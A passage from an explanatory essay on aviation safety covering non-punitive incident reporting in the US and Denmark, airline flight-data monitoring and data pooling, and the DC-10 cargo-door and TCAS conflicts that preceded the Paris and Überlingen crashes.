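Many airline employees can also report through an Aviation Safety Action Program, which an airline sets up by agreement with the FAA and usually with a union. A committee with one member from each party reviews the reports and tries to agree on whether to accept each one and what to do about it. NASA keeps senders' names from the FAA unless a report describes a crime or an accident, but an FAA representative sits on this program's committee. The committee can question the person who reported, as NASA's analysts can, but it can also recommend retraining.

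If the FAA knows of the event only because of the report, and the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not punish the person. If the FAA has independent evidence and the committee accepts the report, it normally responds with something milder than a fine or suspension, such as counselling or a warning. The committee does not accept reports of crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. A pilot whose report it rejects may need the NASA waiver, so pilots have good reason to send NASA a copy within the ten days. Controllers have a similar programme, and those it covers cannot use the NASA waiver.

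Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a similar rule for its mandatory reports. It promises not to prosecute an inadvertent breach that it learns of only through a report, unless the breach involved gross negligence. The promise appears in GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of airlines, regulators and unions.

### Denmark's law of 2001

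Danish pilots and controllers had much weaker protection in the 1990s. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

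Danish air traffic controllers also had reason to fear punishment. *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003) includes an account of this by Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. The authorities had prosecuted controllers over losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and newspapers were pursuing airlines aggressively over safety. Controllers therefore did not report some of these incidents. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament unanimously passed a new law in 2001.

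Denmark's law, which took effect in August 2001, requires pilots, controllers and certain others to report incidents, and they can be fined if they don't. In return, if they report within 72 hours, the authorities cannot prosecute or discipline them on the basis of the report. This protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity without authority is an offence. According to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in the online aviation encyclopedia SKYbrary, no other Danish law guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable act.

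As in the United States after 1979, people are protected only if they send in a report themselves. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller must report it too to be protected. Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so investigators know whom to interview. Naviair keeps the reports in a locked compartment that only the investigators can open. The company can still retrain controllers, restrict their duties or remove them from the job if they are no longer competent, but not as a punishment.

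Naviair's controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. GAIN Working Group E also gives figures for losses of separation alone, the most direct comparison available. Reports of these roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The 15 earlier reports therefore all seem to have concerned losses of separation, while most of the 980 concerned events that controllers had not been reporting at all.

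The regulator's own figures also suggest a large increase in reporting. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, lists 3,617 reports from all parts of aviation in 2002. About 24%, or nearly 870, concerned air traffic control. Reports on flight operations, which pilots had been filing before the law, rose by more than 75%.

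Denmark made other changes in 2001 besides granting immunity. Reporting became compulsory, and the regulator listed what people had to report, including technical failures and small deviations from procedure. Naviair let controllers report from any computer, wrote to each of them about the new system and held briefings. It also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told people what had come of their reports. Any of these changes could have increased reporting, and part of the rise may have been a recovery from the slump after 1997.

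Cases in which protection failed give better evidence about fear. Danish reporting slumped after a loss of confidentiality, without any new punishment. In the Netherlands, a Delta Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because a 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Julian Moxon of FlightGlobal reported that the number of incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half. Fear of exposure or prosecution probably explains the fall in both countries, since neither a new reporting form nor a change in the duty to report seems to explain it.

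### Carelessness and self-protection

Bond's main objection was that the waiver let people escape accountability, which he said was different from protecting them from self-incrimination. Some supporters of incident reporting share part of this concern. In a foreword to the GAIN guide, the psychologist James Reason criticises the "no-blame" approach that became popular in the 1990s. He writes that it failed to deal with people who knowingly, and often repeatedly, did dangerous things, and that it offered no good way to distinguish them from people who made honest mistakes.

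Protections for reporters usually cover honest mistakes and exclude the worst conduct, as the American and Danish rules try to do. Reason reports that aviation organisations consider only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events culpable. If that is right, people can report most mistakes without fear, and punishing those mistakes would do little good because nobody chose to make them. The American waiver is also hard to abuse repeatedly, since anyone found to have committed a violation loses it for five years.

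But these rules do protect some carelessness, and New Zealand's experience suggests why a regulator might accept that. Its Civil Aviation Authority has tried to punish only recklessness, but the country's aviation law also made carelessness an offence. The authority believed this was why many people hesitated to report. Almost any mistake can look careless afterwards, so a promise that excludes carelessness gives pilots little assurance.

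The other complaint is that people file reports to protect themselves, and they certainly do. Martin advises private pilots to file a NASA report if anything happens, and the airline that annoyed Bond told its crews much the same. Defenders of the waiver reply that a report can be useful whatever the motive. A pilot who writes only to avoid a fine may still reveal that "remain clear" sounds like "cleared" on a busy frequency. James Kramer of NASA told Congress in 1979 that 70% of the reports in the database contained information about human error, and that people often described mistakes they would not admit to anyone else.

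Self-protection can still make a report less informative. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes a two-year study of an unnamed organisation of 1,400 people in a safety-critical industry. At first, employees reported incidents to their line managers, who typically responded with reprimands or extra training. Employees were quick to confess because a brief admission of error ended the matter before anyone asked harder questions. One admitted withholding the truth because the manager had already assumed a simpler and more favourable explanation. Six months into the study, the organisation switched to confidential reports handled by experienced colleagues. The number of reports rose, and they became more relevant and detailed.

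The employees' main explanation was that they could now make a difference, and the end of punishment mattered less to them. This evidence comes from one organisation, and people may not like to admit they had been afraid, but it fits the Danish case, where controllers gained investigators and feedback along with immunity. NASA's reports have an advantage over the old confessions to managers because they don't go to a boss who wants a convenient answer. But the waiver requires only a written report of the incident, so a pilot who wants only protection has little reason to add detail.

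### More reports and fewer accidents

More reports lead to fewer accidents only if somebody finds the hazards in them and removes them. Dekker and Laursen found evidence that confidentiality affects reporting, but less evidence that the amount of reporting is linked to how much an organisation learns. They cite a review of 58 studies of safety programmes in several industries, in which the effects on learning were almost impossible to separate from other factors. In very safe industries, serious incidents are also too rare for a fall in their number to prove much.

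A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reported air traffic incidents in Europe fell by 17% in 2013 after years of increases. A review covered by the Flight Safety Foundation could not determine whether flying had become safer or people had reported less.

Denmark came closer to showing a benefit with runway incursions. The new reports revealed many situations that could have led to an incursion, and in autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign aimed at airlines, flying clubs, training schools and others. Its analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Incursions by Danish private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The rise in 2003 may only mean that the campaign had taught pilots what to report. The later fall is more encouraging, because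 there is no sign that people had generally stopped reporting. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year between 2001 and early 2007. To tell whether each flight had become safer, the regulator would also need to know how many flights private pilots made in those years.

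## Monitoring recorded data from ordinary flights

Flight-data monitoring tells an airline how many landings it made and how many went badly, without relying on anyone's willingness to report. The Danish regulator lacked this information. British Airways has monitored flight data since the 1960s. Most US airlines started about 30 years later, largely because they and their pilots feared how others would use the data.

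### From crash recorders to an international standard

In 1958 the US government began requiring airliners to carry flight recorders, which helped investigators reconstruct accidents. The first ones recorded time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the times of radio transmissions. Some airlines realised they could also study recordings of flights on which nothing had gone wrong. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), which reprints and updates a study by Congress's auditors, British Airways began in 1962 by checking whether aircraft design standards matched what happened in service. TAP Air Portugal started the same year, and its analysts worked through the data by hand. In the late 1960s TWA monitored a few values from approaches and landings. Over time, airlines became more interested in how crews flew.

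In 1991 the FAA commissioned a study of the practice from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation that had been promoting it. The foundation finished the study in 1993. It coined the name "flight operational quality assurance" (FOQA) and recommended a voluntary trial. The FAA began the trial in July 1995 with a budget of $5.5 million, and paid for recorders on 15 Boeing 737s at each of Continental, United and US Airways. By the end of 1997, four US airlines and about 33 others had programmes.

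ICAO made flight data monitoring an international standard from January 1, 2005, for airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes. SKYbrary's *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)* reproduces the standard, which requires programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. Programmes remained voluntary in the United States. The FAA had approved only 14 by June 2004, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004).

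### From a recording to a monthly total

The crash-protected recorder typically keeps only about the last 25 hours of flight, and older models wear out if staff download them often. Many airlines therefore fit a second device, the quick-access recorder, with a disk or memory card that mechanics can easily remove. It can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement, such as altitude and landing gear position. It samples most of them once a second, but may sample vertical acceleration 16 times a second to catch the jolt of a landing.

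In the US trials, mechanics collected the disks every 3 to 20 days and sent them to a central office. Newer aircraft can transmit the data wirelessly once they reach the gate. Airbus, in *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)*, advises airlines to monitor at least 90% of their flights.

Software then searches each flight for exceedances. US airlines typically defined between 40 and 80 kinds, each with its own limit. A limit usually sets a value for a phase of flight, and often a minimum duration. *FOQA*, an account of British Airways' programme by Holtom, one of the airline's captains, gives the example of a bank angle of more than 35 degrees for two seconds at heights above 500 feet. If the limits are too tight, analysts have too much to check and crews stop taking the results seriously. British Airways found 400 to 500 exceedances a month, most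 of them very minor.

Airlines also grade severity. The FAA's guidance suggests that an airline might count every bank angle above 45 degrees but consider contacting the crew only if the angle reached 60. British Airways scored each exceedance from 0 (no risk) to 100 (imminent danger, such as the start of an urgent warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground). Pilots, engineers and the regulator helped set the scores. Adding up the scores gave the airline a better measure of safety than counting exceedances, because one near-collision with a hillside could outweigh many slightly fast approaches.

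Some exceedances are false alarms. Software can reject a reading that jumps by a physically impossible amount, but an analyst has to recognise when a crew had a good reason for an unusual manoeuvre. One US airline deleted an exceedance for heavy rudder use because the aircraft had been landing in a crosswind.

To protect the crew, the software removes the flight number and the day of the month and stores them in a separate file. The gatekeeper, usually the union pilot who questions crews, can look up the crew's names for a limited time. At British Airways the union also knew how often each pilot's flights produced exceedances, but managers saw only a code. The union spoke to any pilot whose record caused concern, and the airline provided any training needed.

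Finally, the airline adds up the exceedances by month, airport, runway and type of aircraft.

### One landing and two runways

A hypothetical airline calls an approach unstable if it breaks any of three limits in the last 500 feet above the runway. The descent rate limit resembles one that Continental used, and the other numbers are invented.

On one flight the target speed is 140 knots. At 600 feet the aircraft is 20 knots too fast and descending at 1,200 feet per minute, but the limits do not yet apply at that height. By 500 feet it has slowed to 154 knots and is descending at 1,150 feet per minute. Five seconds later the descent rate drops below 1,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft lands normally.

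| Measurement below 500 feet | Limit | This landing | Exceedance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | Over 1,000 feet per minute for 3 seconds | Over 1,000 for 5 seconds, with a peak of 1,150 | Yes |
| Speed | Over 15 knots above target for 3 seconds | At most 14 knots above target | No |
| Wing flaps | Not yet in the landing position | In position since 620 feet | No |

The software counts the approach as unstable. The airline assigns descent rates of up to 1,300 feet per minute to its mildest severity level, so nobody contacts the crew. If the crew had slowed their descent four seconds earlier, the software would have recorded no event, although the flight would have been almost as risky.

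Over a year the airline records 45 unstable approaches in 3,000 landings on runway A, and 30 in 600 landings on runway B. Runway A has more unstable approaches, but its rate is 1.5%, compared with 5% on runway B. If the two runways had the same underlying rate, runway B would have had about 12 or 13, so 30 is very unlikely to be chance.

The analysts cannot tell from the figures alone what causes the difference. Controllers may be keeping aircraft too high on the way to runway B, or the airline may use that runway mainly in bad weather. To find out, the analysts could compare flights in similar weather and ask some of the crews. The analysts also cannot conclude that a crash is three times as likely on runway B, since nearly all unstable approaches end safely.

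On October 3, 2010, a Boeing 767 landed so hard on runway 09 at Bristol, England, that it damaged its fuselage structure. AAIB's *Boeing 767-324, G-OOBK* (2012) found that the airline's monitoring had not identified a high rate of hard landings on that runway. *How bad is Bristol's Runway 09?*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes the investigators' figures, which show seven hard landings in 2,855 arrivals at Bristol. Six were among the 709 arrivals on runway 09, and one was on the same strip in the opposite direction. If both directions had been equally risky, the chance of a split this uneven would have been roughly one in 800.

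The airline had analysed hard landings by airport but not by runway, and it had not set a rate of hard landings at which it would act. The British regulator's guide, *Flight Data Monitoring* (Civil Aviation Authority, 2013), now recommends that airlines analyse hard landings by runway and set such a rate.

### What airlines changed, and the effect on accidents

British Airways provides the clearest example of improvement with before-and-after figures. In 1991 its crews were getting many false warnings that they were too close to the ground. The airline analysed 300 warnings and found only 13% were genuine. Crews responded correctly to 40% of all the warnings and did not respond to a fifth of the genuine ones (about eight). The airline changed its policy, added the warnings to simulator training and helped the manufacturer improve the equipment. In a later sample of 120 warnings, crews responded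 correctly every time. It is hard to say which of the three changes mattered most.

TAM, a Brazilian airline, started monitoring in 2002 and reported by 2004 that its most serious exceedances had fallen by 82%. Continental used its data to list the ten airports where its crews made the most unstable approaches. It then wrote articles for pilots, put warnings in their chart binders and covered the problem in training. Within a year the worst airport had dropped off the list. Some improvement was likely anyway, because an airport that tops such a list has often had an unusually bad year.

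Airlines also used the data to get other organisations to fix problems. One found that its aircraft were descending too fast towards a runway because the approach procedure was too steep, and the FAA changed the procedure. United investigated false warnings on approaches to runway 31 at New York's La Guardia airport. The airport had left on a radio beam meant for aircraft landing in the opposite direction.

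It is much harder to show that monitoring prevents accidents. Holtom cites an insurer's comparison in which airlines that had monitored flight data for more than 14 years had less than half the accident rate of US airlines. But the airlines that adopted monitoring early may also have had better training, newer aircraft or more money, and they flew in different places. A single airline has too few accidents to show whether monitoring works. An FAA contractor assumed that airlines lost two aircraft per million departures. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would lose one aircraft every five years on average. If monitoring halved the risk, the airline would lose one every ten years, and it could take decades to distinguish that improvement from luck.

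The same contractor estimated that monitoring 50 aircraft would cost about $760,000 a year and save $1.65 million. Only $165,000 of the savings would come from safety, assuming a hypothetical 1% fall in accident costs. The rest would come from fuel and engine maintenance, so on these figures an airline could justify the programme without proving that it prevented accidents.

### Pooling data in ASIAS

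One airline may see too few events at an airport to notice a problem that many airlines share. In the United States, airlines pool their data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines de-identified flight data and crew reports with FAA information such as radar tracks. ASIAS grew from seven airlines to 22, which together operated most US commercial flights (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). Each airline signs an agreement about how its data may be used, and several lend experts to help with the analysis. In return, the airlines get studies that only programme members can see.

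The results go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a government and industry group that chooses safety measures. CAST also uses ASIAS to check whether those measures work. Definitions published by ICAO show that the monitoring covers unstable approaches, stall warnings, collision alerts and terrain warnings.

Terrain warnings, like those British Airways analysed, were among the first subjects ASIAS studied. Aviation Week's *CAST Tackles New And Old Safety Problems* describes pilots getting these warnings as they descended through the mountains towards Oakland, California. A single warning might reflect a crew mistake, but repeated warnings in the same place suggest a problem with the route or the altitudes controllers assign.

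In 2009 CAST began a study of terrain warnings, using several databases with records going back to 1981. CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018) describes one of the measures that followed, a review of the lowest altitudes that controllers may assign to aircraft they are steering by radar. Raising these altitudes in mountainous terrain had already stopped the warnings on flights to one airport, a case the Flight Safety Foundation lists among the successes of flight-data monitoring. NASA had learned of a similar hazard at Las Vegas in 1976 because two people reported it. With pooled data, analysts could look for such hazards without waiting for a report.

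Pooled flight data can also help interpret a rise in reports. In a recent analysis, ASIAS noted that pilots and controllers were reporting more low-altitude alerts and ground-proximity events, possibly because they had become more aware of the danger. Provisional figures from the flight data showed a slight rise in one type of terrain warning between May 2019 and April 2024, so greater awareness may explain only part of the increase in reports.

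However, a danger can go unnoticed even when it has been recorded many times. In 2006 an airliner crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway. Analysts later searched the incident records and found 116 earlier cases of the same mistake. One of the analysts told the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) that it was disappointing not to have seen the accident coming. Probably no single airline had more than one such case in its own records. Once the analysts knew what to look for, they identified 22 contributing factors and nine airport layouts that made the mistake more likely.

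ASIAS also depends on aircraft operators collecting data. The US Army, whose helicopter was involved in the 2025 collision near Washington, had no flight-data monitoring.

### What pilots and airlines wanted in return

US pilots and airlines mainly feared that the FAA or the airline might use the data to punish pilots, that journalists might obtain it under freedom of information law, and that people suing an airline after a crash might use it in court.

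The first two were easier to deal with. In 1995 the FAA promised in a letter not to punish anyone on the basis of FOQA data, and a rule that took effect in 2001 made the promise binding for programmes the FAA had approved. The rule does not protect crimes or deliberate acts. A 1996 law allowed the FAA to keep voluntarily submitted safety information from the public. Airlines' agreements with unions limited punishment by managers. At British Airways, for instance, recorded data alone could not justify disciplinary action.

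Courts never gave airlines' safety data full protection. After a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, a court refused to treat an airline's voluntary safety information as privileged but limited its disclosure. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, another court recognised a qualified privilege for American Airlines' safety reporting programme. John O'Brien, safety director of the Air Line Pilots Association, advised airlines to analyse the data quickly and keep only the trends. At the end of 1997, three of the four US airlines with programmes were destroying detailed data within 30 days. Destroying the data protects pilots but prevents analysts from returning to old flights with new questions. The Civil Aviation Authority now considers it essential to keep much of the data for long-term study.

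Some people thought airlines were asking for too much. Don Phillips, who covered aviation for *The Washington Post*, agreed that people who shared data needed some protection from the FAA but argued against secrecy. He quoted another journalist, James McKenna, who thought fear of lawsuits was an excuse and that airlines that did not share what they knew would condemn passengers to die.

The need for protection also shaped the argument over whether the US should make monitoring compulsory. Stuart Matthews, the Flight Safety Foundation's president, favoured a mandate because many smaller airlines seemed unlikely to volunteer. Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United, pointed out that the legal protections covered only voluntary programmes, so compulsion would reopen disputes that had taken years to settle. He feared that without protection pilots would "manage the disc" instead of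 the flight.

The evidence on pilots' attitudes comes mostly from union officials and programme managers, who wanted monitoring to succeed, rather than from surveys of pilots. O'Brien said his union strongly supported it, partly because recorded heights and speeds could back up pilots' complaints, for example that controllers were forcing them into steep, fast approaches. United's programme manager was "pleasantly surprised" by how readily pilots accepted it. Alaska Airlines needed two and a half years of negotiations, during which it recruited some of the pilots most opposed to the programme to help oversee it. Managers at both airlines said that support depended on protection. Alaska's safety director predicted that if the FAA wrote the wrong rule, no airline would have any quick-access recorders left.

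### Looking for flights that break no limit

Irving Statler, who ran a NASA project on flight-data software in the 1990s, argued that exceedances were rare and that airlines focusing on them were discarding the other 97% of their data. O'Brien's related concern was that airlines knew what their manuals said about flying but did not have a good grasp of what crews normally did.

British Airways stored the highest and lowest values of certain measurements from every flight, whether or not they broke a limit. When it plotted the steepest bank angle below 500 feet on each flight, it found one peak at 3 degrees and a smaller one at 20. Every angle above 11 degrees came from flights making a low turn to reach a runway at Hong Kong's old airport, Kai Tak. Crews exceeded the 30-degree limit on 18 of those 1,079 approaches. The full data showed that the approach required every crew to bank steeply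 near the ground, whereas a list of exceedances alone might have made those 18 crews look careless.

NASA went further with software that looked for unusual flights without preset limits. It used a statistical technique called singular value decomposition to reduce the many measurements from a flight to a few numbers that captured its main features, then compared those numbers with the airline's normal pattern and flagged flights that did not fit. NASA tried the idea at Alaska Airlines, using data from six aircraft. The method could reveal problems that nobody had thought to define, although some of the flagged flights might have only a faulty sensor.

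Statler saw this as an addition to exceedances, not a replacement. If most crews bend the same rule, the software will not flag it because the behavior is now normal. A fixed limit will still catch it if one has been set.

Simulator sessions sometimes help an airline explain an odd flight. The Civil Aviation Authority describes an airline that was reviewing go-arounds and found that one crew had taken more than 30 seconds to raise the landing gear after moving the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next round of simulator sessions, which showed how easily the pilot flying could forget the gear if the other pilot did not call out that the aircraft was climbing.

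## Two warnings that came before a crash: the DC-10 cargo door and conflicting collision-avoidance orders

The United near miss of 1974 might have helped TWA's pilots if they had heard about it, but knowing about a hazard is not always enough to prevent a crash. In 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 lost a cargo door and landed safely, and in 2001 two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other. Investigators identified the main problems within months and made them public. The same problems then led to crashes that killed 346 people, 629 days after the DC-10 lost its door, and 71 people, 516 days after the Japanese near miss. Nobody died in either of the earlier events, but both were officially accidents because the DC-10 had substantial damage and nine people on one of the Japanese jets had serious injuries.

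### A door that could seem closed

The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches. The NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973) explains how the door was supposed to close. A baggage handler first ran an electric motor that turned four latches around rollers on the door sill. If the latches turned far enough, pressure on the door could not force them back. The handler then closed an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent in the door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit.

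If the latches had not fully closed, the pins could not slide into place and the handle was supposed to jam. The vent would then stay open, which would keep the aircraft from pressurizing normally, and the light would stay on. But all these safeguards depended on the same linkage, which could bend. Tests by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, showed that a push of about 120 pounds would close the handle without the pins in place.

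At Detroit on June 12, 1972, the latch motor on a DC-10's cargo door had too little voltage and stopped early. The cargo handler couldn't close the door's handle normally and forced it with a knee. The vent sat slightly crooked, so the handler showed it to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. A bent tube inside the door had probably touched the warning light's switch, which needed to move less than an eighth of an inch to turn the light off.

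McDonnell Douglas already knew that the motors sometimes failed to close the latches, because three airlines had complained. On May 30, thirteen days before the flight, it issued a bulletin recommending thicker wiring. The bulletin described the problem as a cause of delays, since ground staff had to operate the latches by hand when the motors failed. Airlines were not required to comply, and American had not yet rewired this aircraft.

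Flight 96 took off with 67 people on board. As it climbed, pressure on the half-closed latches strained two bolts that held the motor's support to the door. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the bolts broke and the door blew off.

The hold lost pressure at once, while the cabin above was still pressurised. Unlike other cargo compartments on the DC-10, this one had no vents to let cabin air escape, so the full difference in pressure pushed down on the cabin floor, which partly collapsed into the hold. The cables from the cockpit to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, and the collapse cut some of them and jammed others. The DC-10's flight controls had considerable backup, but all the cables ran through the same floor.

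Captain Bryce McCormick had no working rudder, and the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, barely responded. He steered with the controls on the wings and landed at Detroit using the two remaining engines. Eleven people had minor injuries. No passengers had been sitting above the rear hold.

### The FAA accepts a voluntary fix

Twenty-four days after the flight, on July 6, the NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations. The first was to change the lock so that nobody could move the handle and vent to their closed positions unless the pins were in place. The second was to add vents between the cabin and the rear hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure there would put less load on the floor.

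FAA head John Shaffer replied the next day that airlines were already checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make the changes in two of McDonnell Douglas's bulletins within 300 hours. The FAA was considering further changes, but early work suggested that complete venting might not be feasible. The NTSB's final report, in February 1973, suggested that even partial venting might help.

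The FAA had also drafted an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. In its account of the later crash, the FAA says that McDonnell Douglas proposed a company campaign to modify the DC-10s instead, and that the agency agreed. The FAA calls this arrangement unprecedented for such an urgent and serious problem.

The account does not explain why the FAA agreed, but it describes the commercial pressure on the manufacturer. McDonnell Douglas was competing with Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many people thought could not support all three wide-body designs, and a defect could hurt sales. Shaffer's letter suggests a more respectable reason, that the airlines had already started the work. Many of them did make the changes and retrain their ground staff.

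### Flight 981

One of the McDonnell Douglas bulletins called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut. The company's records showed that it had fitted the plate to a DC-10 then flying for Turkish Airlines, but the work had been started before delivery and never finished. Incorrect adjustments to the locking pins and the warning switch added to the danger.

The aircraft stopped at Orly airport, Paris, on March 3, 1974. The handler who closed the rear cargo door noticed nothing unusual. French investigators later found that a door in this condition could close without excessive force, so the handler may not have felt the resistance that the one at Detroit had. The door had a window for checking the pins, but nobody looked through it, and it was too narrow to be much use.

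Flight 981 left for London with 346 people on board, most of them because of a strike at British Airways. At about 11,000 feet the door came off and the floor collapsed. Six passengers fell out, still in their seats. The collapse cut all the cables to the elevators, and the crew could not regain control. The DC-10 crashed into a forest 77 seconds later.

The French investigation bureau, BEA, contrasts the lightly loaded floor of Flight 96 with the heavily loaded floor of Flight 981, the Turkish aircraft, which had passengers and seats above the hold. Flight 96 survived partly because that part of its cabin was nearly empty, so its survival was no reason to expect the next crew to land safely.

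Four days after the crash, the FAA issued a directive requiring the door modifications that the bulletins had described since 1972. Two weeks later it required a better locking system. In 1975 it ordered changes to help cabin floors withstand a sudden loss of pressure on Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus wide-bodies as well as the DC-10.

### Whether a directive would have saved Flight 981

The FAA's defence is that a directive might not have prevented the crash, because the aircraft's records already showed the support plate in place. This is a fair point, since Turkish Airlines could have used the same false records to show that it had complied. BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines* adds that the modifications were insufficient as well as incomplete.

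But the NTSB had asked for vents as well as a plate. Vents of adequate size would have reduced the load on the floor whatever caused the door to open. The French commission of inquiry also criticised the voluntary approach for failing to alert the people concerned properly. It recommended directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, regardless of cost.

The FAA could realistically have made the door fix compulsory in 1972. It had already drafted the directive, and after the crash it issued one in four days. The floor was harder to fix. Even after 346 people died, the FAA took until 1975 to order changes to it, so Shaffer's doubts about venting were probably sincere. The FAA could still have ordered the door fix immediately and allowed more time for the floor.

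Even then, the FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners already in service until 1989, after a United 747 lost a door near Honolulu and nine passengers died. A Pan Am 747's door had opened in a similar incident in 1987, and the NTSB listed the slow response by Boeing and the FAA among the contributing causes of the United accident.

### How the onboard system pairs its orders

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is the last defence against a midair collision. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, describes it in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A computer on each aircraft tracks others nearby through their transponders, the radio devices that report altitude. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic when less than 48 seconds remain and can order a climb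 or descent when less than 35 seconds remain. The ordered rate is usually 1,500 feet per minute, and its calculations allow the pilot five seconds to react.

The TCAS computers on the two aircraft coordinate their orders, so if one crew must climb, the other must descend. This makes doing the opposite of an order much more dangerous than ignoring it. Suppose both aircraft start at the same altitude and have 30 seconds left once the pilots react. If both pilots obey, each aircraft climbs or descends about 750 feet and they pass roughly 1,500 feet apart. If one pilot stays level, they still pass about 750 feet apart. But if that pilot does the opposite of the order, both aircraft go the same way and may collide.

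### The Japanese near miss of 2001

On January 31, 2001, a Japan Airlines 747 was climbing out of Tokyo while a Japan Airlines DC-10 cruised at 37,000 feet. SKYbrary's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) describes how a controller realised late that their paths would cross and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment, TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

The DC-10 crew obeyed TCAS and the 747 crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's pilots dived more steeply. The 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. The sudden manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

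The 747's captain thought the controller had taken the DC-10 into account. He could also see the DC-10 and judged that descending would avoid it. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* reports that he also said the 747 lacked the thrust to climb and might have stalled. Investigators said that pilots at such heights and speeds can hardly judge another aircraft's path by eye until it is very close. They found that obeying TCAS would have prevented the near miss.

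The investigators' interim report came out on June 22, 2001, more than a year before the collision in Germany. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) shows that the investigators had already identified the communication mix-ups and the manoeuvre against TCAS as the cause. They asked the Japanese government to review communication between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training and study how pilots react to collision warnings. The study would not by itself have told pilots what to do.

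Japan Airlines later changed its procedures to put TCAS orders ahead of controllers' instructions. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the investigators intended to ask ICAO to make this the international rule. By then, two aircraft had collided over Germany. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's final report, *日本航空株式会社所属ボーイング式７４７－４００Ｄ型ＪＡ８９０４* (2002), is dated July 12, 2002, eleven days after the collision.

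In October 1998 the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already advised pilots who received conflicting instructions to follow TCAS. But this was only guidance, and neither aircraft in the German collision came from a member state. ICAO's documents were less clear. One allowed pilots to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict, and the clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The BFU accepted in principle that a pilot should have the final say, but argued that in this situation the pilot had no better information than TCAS.

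### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

One night, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 carrying two were flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on paths that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and was moving between two desks to handle a delayed Airbus. A colleague was resting, as was usual at night. Technical work had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment and tried to phone Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

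| Seconds before collision | Distance apart, in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | 8.5 | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | 7.1 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | 5.7 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | 4.3 | TCAS ordered the 757 to descend faster |
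| 13 | 2.5 | The 757 crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear |
| 8 | 1.5 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had just started to follow the controller's instruction to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the order twice, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Meanwhile, the controller saw the Tupolev descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

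Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not also directed the 757 to descend. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The TCAS version on the Japanese jets could not reverse its orders in a situation like theirs. The newer version on both aircraft at Überlingen could in principle have told the 757 to climb and the Tupolev to descend, but only under these conditions:

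- At least nine seconds had passed since the first order.
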